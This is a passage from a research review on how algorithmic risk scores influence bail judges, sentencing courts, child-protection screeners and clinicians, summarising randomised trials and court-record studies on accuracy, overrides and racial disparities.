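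That result does not rule out an effect of the PSA on accuracy. A trial of this size could not reliably detect a reduction of two errors in every 100 cases, even though a busy court would probably want a tool that achieved it.

### The judge against the tool

When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to find out which was right, but the records show only what happened after the judge's actual decision. If the judge imposed bail where the tool would have recommended a signature bond, the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the highest and lowest number of errors the tool could have made, given the records.

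Even at the end of this range most favourable to the tool, using it in place of the judge would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people, with no clear difference in false negatives. Replacing the judge with Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts as the PSA, also led to more unnecessary bail.

Whether the PSA's harshness makes it worse than the judge depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. Many people would consider the new arrest worse, and for them the data do not show whether the judge or the PSA was better. No weighting that the researchers tried made the PSA clearly better.

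Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the judge should see the PSA. Their best rule would show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. This would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Women and men in the bail trial

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In their data, the share of women who received a signature bond was 79 per cent without the PSA and 84 per cent with it. For men, the shares were 74 and 72 per cent.

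Nearly all of the change for women came from non-white women, whose share was 79 per cent without the PSA and 92 per cent with it. White women's share was about 79 per cent in both groups. The data included only 154 non-white women, and a gap of this size in one of several subgroups could be due to chance. Overall, the researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

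### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the child-protection agency. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Each team had about six members, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers.

A team heard the caller's allegation before one member opened the tool. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in treatment-group families and no score for control-group families. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again, so the researchers could follow the effects for months.

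The score summarised the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of foster care within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance. The model did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that it lacked, and they knew what it left out.

Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. The results below compare all treatment cases with all control cases, whether or not the team looked at the score. They therefore measure the effect of offering a score, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading one.

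The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which the agency did not produce and the model did not use. Their "harm index" combined five counts, including visits for injuries and visits that a doctor recorded as maltreatment. In the 2026 version of the paper, access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). It also reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, a difference in injury admissions at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

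A version from early 2025 reported a 29 per cent reduction in injuries. That figure covered only the 3,431 children whom the agency heard about in the trial's first year, with at least eight months of hospital visits to observe for each child. The later analysis uses the full sample of 4,681. The larger sample probably explains much of the change in the estimate, because the added children had less time for an effect to appear, and the agency began showing scores for control families as soon as the trial ended.

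Access to the tool had its largest proportional effect on the worst cases, reducing the number of children in the top 1 per cent of the harm index by about two thirds. Grimon and Mills estimate that this meant about 20 fewer children in that group and saved at least $1.25 million in public costs, compared with about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. This estimate assumes that the tool entirely prevented the maltreatment of all 20 children. The researchers acknowledge that some had probably already been maltreated, but calculate that the tool would still pay for itself if only a quarter of the saving were real.

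### Better choices without more investigations

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. But they seem to have chosen different children when they had it. Among the children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though the difference was only marginally significant. Among those they did investigate, investigators recorded injuries for 6 per cent of children when the team did not have the score and about 11 per cent when it did. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries.

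Better selection can explain the whole reduction in harm only if investigations are very effective. The treatment and control groups had the same potential for harm at the start. If the 70 per cent of children whom the teams did not investigate were 0.06 standard deviations less prone to harm than their counterparts in the control group, the 30 per cent whom they did investigate must have been about 0.14 more prone to it than the investigated children in the control group. Yet harm across the whole treatment group fell by 0.05, so the investigations would have to have prevented all of this extra harm and slightly more.

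That is a large effect for an investigation, given that children in foster care differ from other children by about 0.5 on the same index. The margins of error allow smaller effects, and the teams may also have chosen other services better, such as voluntary family visits.

Almost all of the reduction in harm was among the 16 per cent of children who had been to hospital in the previous six months for something that might indicate maltreatment. Access to the tool made no measurable difference for the others. The teams did not have the children's medical records, so the score may have helped them recognise danger that the records would have shown.

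The trial did not directly test Grimon and Mills's suggestion that the score helped by freeing workers to concentrate on the new allegation. They acknowledge that seeing any score, whatever the number, might have drawn workers' attention to the family's history. A third group that received only a reminder to check the history would help to separate the two effects.

### What the score alone would have done

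The Colorado trial had no group in which the score alone determined whether the agency investigated, because the law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of control children with the highest scores.

When the team and this rule agreed, hospital records already showed the outcome. When the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have done no worse without the visit. This assumption favours the algorithm. When the rule would have investigated a child whom the team had left alone, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit of a visit.

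Children did better when teams used the score than under the algorithm-only rule, provided that a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. A larger benefit seems unlikely, because one standard deviation is twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. However, the difference between teams using the score and the algorithm-only rule was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams, but weaker evidence that teams with the score did better than the score alone.

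An agency could also leave most decisions to its staff but require a visit for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control average without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool, a difference that was again only marginally significant (p = 0.070). A rule like this might have found many children in danger before workers could see the score, but once they could, they seem to have found most of these children themselves.

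### Race and income in the Colorado trial

Without the score, the teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. The gap was smaller with the score, partly because workers investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. The researchers found no measurable increase in harm. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, by contrast, the score appeared to widen the racial gap in detention.

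Following the algorithm-only rule would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the score. The teams with the score avoided much of this increase. Estimated reductions in harm were larger for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for others, so the lower rate of investigation does not seem to have made Black children less safe.

But these results depend on small numbers. Only 3.6 per cent of the children, about 170 across both groups, were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29 per cent. The 2026 version also corrects an earlier claim about the statistical significance of the disparity results. A similar trial in a county with more Black families would be much more informative about race.

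### Supervisors in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for some cases they received a risk score alongside the usual records. They responded mainly to high scores. The children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment.

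| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Teams of about six workers | Supervisors |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No increase in investigations | More services and foster-care placements |
| Evidence of benefit | Less harm in hospital records | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Racial disparities | Smaller, but based on few Black children | No evidence that they grew |

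The stage of the decision may explain why only the Northampton supervisors acted more often on high scores. In Colorado, the team could not investigate an allegation that did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the family's long history gave it a high score. Managers there had also trained workers not to decide from the score alone. The Northampton supervisors were choosing where to direct extra scrutiny, so they may have had more freedom to act on the score.

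Group discussion is another possible reason. Six people discussing a case weigh the score against everything any of them has noticed, while a supervisor working alone may have less other information to weigh it against. In the Colorado data, larger teams seemed to benefit more from the tool, but Grimon and Mills could not distinguish this from chance. Neither explanation is certain, because the two trials differed in several ways.

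The trials also measured benefit differently. Fewer reports may not mean less maltreatment, because reports depend on who sees a child and decides to call. Placing a child in foster care, for example, might reduce later reports about the family even if it did the child no good, because the child no longer lives there. Hospital records are less affected by this problem. In Colorado, later reports fell by an estimated 5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

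The increase in placements also raises the stakes in Northampton, because taking a child from home can prevent serious injury but is a severe step if the child was safe. Baron and colleagues conclude that a score can improve targeting while staff keep their discretion. The drop in later reports supports that conclusion, but it does not show how many of the additional placements were necessary.

A smaller trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman (2022), *Does Access to an Algorithmic Decision-Making Tool Change Child Protective Service Caseworkers' Investigation Decisions?*, tested a similar tool but had too few cases to detect moderate effects reliably. Grimon and Mills explain that it randomised access by team and day, so all the families a team discussed that day were in the same group. This gives less information than randomising each family separately, because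 those families share workers and workload. A family might also be reported again on a day when its team was in the other group, which makes longer-term effects hard to measure.

### A score that comes with a prompt

Hospitals often deliver a score together with a reminder to act, which can make it hard to separate the effects of the two. Christopher Manz and colleagues (2020) tested such a combination in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. They wanted to encourage oncologists to ask seriously ill patients about the patients' goals and wishes, a conversation doctors often postpone.

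The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at cancer practices. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Clinicians then received a weekly list of up to six high-risk patients with upcoming appointments, and a text message on the day of each appointment. They also received emails comparing how often they and their colleagues had serious illness conversations with patients. The practices adopted this system in a random order, so the researchers could compare practices that had started using it with others that had not.

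| | Visits with a conversation, usual practice | Visits with a conversation, new system |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk patients | 3.6% | 15.2% |

The combination of predictions, text messages and comparison emails changed what clinicians did, but the trial cannot show how much of the change came from the predictions. A text message naming a patient might have prompted a conversation even if the clinic had picked the name by hand. The comparison emails might have increased conversations even without a list of patients. To separate these effects, a trial would need some clinicians who received only the predictions and others who received only the reminders.

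Clinicians were also free to ignore the system. Even with the list and the reminders, about 85 per cent of visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes, but a clinician might also have known that the patient was not ready to talk, or might have discussed the subject at an earlier visit.

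## Court records before and after scores were introduced

Randomised trials are rare in courts, and the one in Wisconsin seems to have covered a single judge. Most courts that adopted a risk score introduced it for every defendant at about the same time. Their records cover many judges over several years, so researchers can see from them how much judges differ and whether a new score's influence lasts. But the records leave out two things researchers need to know to judge whether a decision was good or bad.

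### What court records leave out

The records show outcomes only for released defendants, a gap known as the selective labels problem. A researcher could assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this assumption fails if judges use information that isn't in the records. Suppose two men have the same score, and the judge detains the one who has threatened a witness. He is probably more dangerous than the other man, so the assumption understates his risk. An algorithm that would have released both men then looks better than it is.

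The records also don't show what the judge was trying to achieve, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A researcher who doesn't know the judge's aim can mistake a harsh punishment for a prediction error. Many researchers try to avoid this problem by studying bail, because bail judges in many places are legally required to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, though they may still consider other things.

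### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, which helps with selective labels. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 defendants who are alike on average.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| New arrests among those released | 180 (20%) | 126 (18%) |

The court knows what happened to all 900 people whom the lenient judge released, so a researcher can calculate how many arrests there would have been if an algorithm had also detained 200 of them. Suppose the 200 with the highest scores account for 80 of the 180 arrests. Detaining them leaves 700 people released and 100 arrests. The strict judge also released 700 people from a similar group, with 126 arrests, so the algorithm would have chosen better at the same release rate. The researcher did not have to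 guess what any detained person would have done. However, the lenient judge chose the other 100 detainees, so this tests the algorithm combined with a lenient judge.

The table also allows a rougher estimate of the arrest rate if the court released everyone. The arrest rate rises by 2 points as the release rate goes from 70 to 90 per cent. If it continued to rise at that pace, it would reach 21 per cent at full release. The estimate would be wrong if the pace changed above the most lenient judge's release rate.

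### The case for following a model

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. They trained a model that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They tried a range of assumptions about what defendants detained by even the most lenient judges would have done if released.

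Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, rather than offences such as robbery.

The judges seem to have had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk rather than detaining the next-riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released dangerous defendants who faced a minor charge. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model keeps a judge's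 general habits but removes much of the variation between cases, so some of that variation was probably harmful.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about how judges weigh detention against misconduct. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with a model's where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Replacing every decision gave better or worse results than judges alone, depending on how bad one considers each kind of error.

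Both studies compare judges with a model the judges did not have. They show how much room there was for improvement, but not what would happen if the judges had a score.

### Kentucky makes its score mandatory

Kentucky courts had used a pretrial score since 1976, though not consistently. In 2011 the state required judges to consider it and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk. On the tool used at that time, 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed.

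Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarise them in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation. If judges had followed the default every time, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

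The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Total releases rose by less, probably because many of these people would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. The change still saved them money.

Judges also differed widely in how often they followed the default. Some released more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others released almost none this way. The median judge released 37 per cent without money bail, and so overrode the default about two thirds of the time.

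Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, so a judge could lose her job for releasing someone who then commits a crime. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell steeply after a reform that included a risk score. That reform also changed many other bail rules, so the score may have contributed little to the drop.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

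The Kentucky reform makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when low and moderate levels began to come with a recommendation not to set money bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail became 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

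Some of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. Albright therefore examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The size of the jump in decisions at that cutoff before the reform suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimated that the recommendation by itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. A year earlier, Albright (2024) had estimated this effect at 50 per cent.

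Another comparison used people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges should be able to tell without a score that these people are low risk, but the share of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is what McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts when judges dislike going against a recommendation. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient because part of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on whoever designed the recommendation. This leniency need not make decisions worse, because if fear of blame was already making judges too harsh, a recommendation to release could move them towards the decision they would make without that fear.

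### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25 per cent of non-violent offenders out of prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores were just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion, a lighter alternative such as probation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

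The recommendation clearly affected these sentences, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with others before and after courts began using the score, they found no change in overall incarceration or sentence length. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores.

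If the scores improved judges' knowledge of risk, this exchange should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges' treatment of young defendants explains part of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of new crime, but judges have long considered it a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the score changed outcomes for defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score.

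| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Judges with the score | Full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The judges diverted many young people despite their high scores, an example of the omitted payoff problem. Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges are also reluctant to lock up young people when they decide bail, whatever the law permits, and that Kleinberg and colleagues may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly. Stevenson and Doleac have good evidence of this reluctance in Virginia, but they did not measure it in New York.

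Stevenson and Doleac also considered two other explanations for why reoffending did not fall. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, but incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the tool was too weak. A model they built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. It is hard to explain much of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome, though, and both the tool and their model still sorted many defendants by risk. Judges may already have known much of what the scores showed.

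Sentences for sex offenders fell on average after a separate score was introduced for them, even though its designers allowed it only to raise the upper end of the recommended sentence for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave political protection to judges who wanted to be lenient. Albright's results from Kentucky fit this explanation.

### Where release did rise

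Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found a clearer change in a large Texas county. They compared people booked just before and just after the county adopted a score. Judges released more people without money bail and detention fell, mainly for poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but they found some sign of a small rise in non-violent reoffending.

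The comparison is convincing because people booked a few days apart should be similar. But because it relies on people booked close to the change, it measures the effect only around that time. A similar study of Kentucky in the summer of 2011 would have found an increase in release but missed the later fall.

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment and found reductions in incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If half of defendants went to jail before risk assessment was introduced, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that about 39 per cent would afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, but the reduction in incarceration would not be small in most courts. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size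 of the reductions.

### Which judges override well

These results don't show whether judges have good reasons when they override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this question using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large US city in the mid-Atlantic region. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The researchers obtained these reports, so they could see most of the private information the judges had.

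The tool recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of those recommendations and 12 per cent of recommendations to release. They may have made some of these overrides only because they preferred to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier will do exactly as well as it does, whatever share the judge releases, so a judge who does worse has ranked people less accurately.

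The researchers had to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone below a given score. For defendants below that score, they compared the judges' release rates with their misconduct rates and extended the line relating the two to a release rate of 100 per cent, as in the invented example above. Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested again. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 per cent for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing.

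Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rates as the judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with the algorithm is the more reliable of the two. Judges had released 88 per cent of the people recommended for release, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. The estimate of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and it changed little when they counted only new arrests or only violent ones, or gave more weight to costlier offences.

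The comparison with random release is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. In the records, 83 per cent of defendants were released before trial, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that this rate would have been 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. If these figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, even though they had higher risk scores on average. Judges may have misjudged defendants that badly, but the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would remove most of the difference between the two rates.

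The results look very different from those in Wisconsin, where the tool did not clearly do better than the judge. One reason is that the Wisconsin comparison also tested the county's cutoffs, while this one holds the release rate fixed and tests only the ranking. Neither study shows how the judges in this city would have decided without a score, so the tool may still have improved their decisions.

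### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second. Experience made no clear difference, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

That group is broader than the 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm. It includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so some of them probably did worse. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm for the broader group and 3.5 points higher for the other judges.

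The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also used facts such as past convictions in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in their use of private information:

- The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it.
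- At the same risk score, the weaker judges set money bail 9.9 points more often. The better judges were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. The weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts, especially race.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to dramatic events. After they heard a case in which someone else's release had ended in a serious violent arrest, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed. The arrest gave judges almost no information about the next defendant, and misconduct did not detectably fall while judges were stricter.

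Angelova and colleagues interpret the gap between the groups mainly as a difference in predictive skill, but some of it could come from prevention. If a judge sends a released man to drug treatment and he stays out of trouble, she looks in the records as if she chose a low-risk man, although the treatment may have been the reason. A court that wanted to learn from its best judges would need to know whether they were predicting or preventing, because teaching others to predict better won't help if the benefit came from treatment.

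### What closer adherence might do

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) estimated what would happen if judges followed recommendations more often. They found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The area judges represented, their age and their previous occupation helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but about half of the variation remained unexplained.

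Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, but defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same recidivism rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the second group followed the tool more closely, courts could release more people without affecting public safety.

This result is encouraging, but it compares different judges rather than tracking changes in the same judges. A judge who already agrees with the tool may be good at spotting the few people it wrongly recommends releasing, but a reluctant judge pressured to comply might not be. Kentucky's experience also suggests that it is hard to get reluctant judges to comply and keep complying.

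### Race and overrides

Judges can make a score's effects unequal by overriding it more often for one group. In slides about the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This result does not appear in the abstract or introduction of the 2025 paper, so it is less settled than the main finding.

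A statewide gap like this can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges in one county follow the recommendation for 70 per cent of both Black and white defendants, and judges in another follow it for 40 per cent of both. The first county has 100 Black and 900 white defendants, and the second has 500 of each. Across the two counties, judges follow the recommendation for 45 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants. The result is just as unequal for Black defendants as if judges had treated them differently, but telling individual judges to ignore race would not fix it.

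The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to judges, who were more often lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants with the same high score.

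People with equal scores may not pose equal risk, so researchers would prefer to compare people with the same potential for misconduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the random assignment of judges to estimate average misconduct risk for each race in New York City. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating people with similar risk differently, whether or not they intended to.

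Angelova and colleagues applied this method to overrides. About a third of their judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have. In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) report that the weaker judges widened the gap between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the better judges narrowed it, so accuracy and equal treatment tended to go together in this city. In the RAND estimates, racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often, which also suggests a benefit from closer adherence.

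### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on the tools. They point out that judges often override them and that the score's influence in Virginia declined over time. This is good evidence that judges don't simply approve whatever the computer suggests. But a high override rate does not rule out over-reliance, because a judge can reject many good recommendations and still follow the bad ones.

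The jumps at cutoffs are clearer evidence that recommendations influence decisions. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. People just on either side of a cutoff have similar risks, so the recommendation probably determined the outcome for some of them. Albright found the same kind of influence where the recommendation gave no new information about risk. This influence may not have done much harm, because the two options may be about equally good in a close case.

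On average, the judges in that city would have done better if they had overridden the scores less often, which suggests that under-reliance was the larger problem there. The declining use of scores in Virginia is harder to interpret because judges may have learned when the tool was wrong, or they may have stopped paying attention to it, and the number of overrides would be the same in both cases.

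## Records from agencies, police, schools, hospitals and employers

Judges in Kentucky could reject a recommendation on their own, but call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes need a supervisor's permission to do so. Since August 2016, the screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the other reports, most of which allege neglect.

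The tool gives every child in a household a score from 1 to 20, based on county records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other services. The screener sees only the household's highest score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the rules for using that score. If it is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees to close the case. In November 2018 the county added a low-risk notice, which recommends closing cases with low scores and no young children. Screeners can reject that recommendation without asking anybody.

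These rules make one kind of override harder than the other. Suppose again that a needless visit is a loss of 1 and a missed child a loss of 4, so a screener should close any case with a risk below 20 per cent. If she finds asking her supervisor half as bad as a needless visit, she will close a case scored as high-risk only when she puts the risk below 10 per cent. She has to ask even when she is right, whereas the judge fears blame only for mistakes. The rule may still be worth having if most of the overrides it discourages would have been mistakes.

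### When the tool showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for values that were not zero, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown to study how staff respond to a tool's errors in real cases, which is rarely possible.

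Screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is better evidence against automation bias than a high override rate, because it shows that screeners overrode the tool more often when they had more reason to.

The screeners may have overridden wrong scores more often than correct ones without noticing that anything was wrong with the tool. Suppose it shows 18 for two families, but the correct score for the second is 12. A screener who reads both families' records and listens to both callers will probably worry less about the second family, and so override its score more often. Screeners in Allegheny could look up most of the facts behind the score, a protection that staff who see only a number would not have.

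Most of the errors were also small. The displayed score usually equalled the correct one or came close, so the study provides less evidence about how staff would respond to a badly wrong score.

### Two comparisons of racial gaps

Before Allegheny County adopted the tool, the share of reports it investigated was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, where investigation is usually the default, the gap fell by 6 points, or about two thirds. A default gives screeners less room to treat similar families differently. The gap also varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced.

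Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the tool and that they still work with the county. They also have interests in a data analytics company. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, although other researchers can examine their data and methods if the county gives them access.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that narrowing the gap had harmed children. Per 1,000 reports about each group, the number that screeners closed but that were followed by a foster-care placement within six months fell from 15 to 12 for white children and from 30 to 27 for Black children. Investigations that led to no placement became less common overall but more common among the highest-risk reports, as one would expect from a default to investigate. Placement is a less independent measure of harm than the hospital records in the Colorado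 trial, because it depends on decisions by the agency and the courts.

The tool looks worse in a different comparison. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had followed the score without any human judgement. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of that paper. The table gives their corrected figures, and its last row applies a stricter cutoff to the counts they published.

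| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only scores that trigger the default | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

At either cutoff, following the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap than the workers did. Part of the 17.9-point gap arises because the cutoff that produced it would have meant investigating many more children of both races. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical because the county never intended to use the tool without people, but it is useful for estimating what would happen if workers stopped overriding the tool.

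The two comparisons are compatible, since workers with the tool can produce a smaller gap than either workers without it or the tool alone. How much the tool helped is less certain, because the simple before-and-after figures in the table show a fall of only 0.7 points. Those figures count children instead of reports, cover fewer years and don't adjust for other changes.

The corrected data also reversed a comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was more accurate. They also point out that the measure is flawed, because an investigation can lead to the foster-care placement the tool is supposed to predict.

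### Effects that fade

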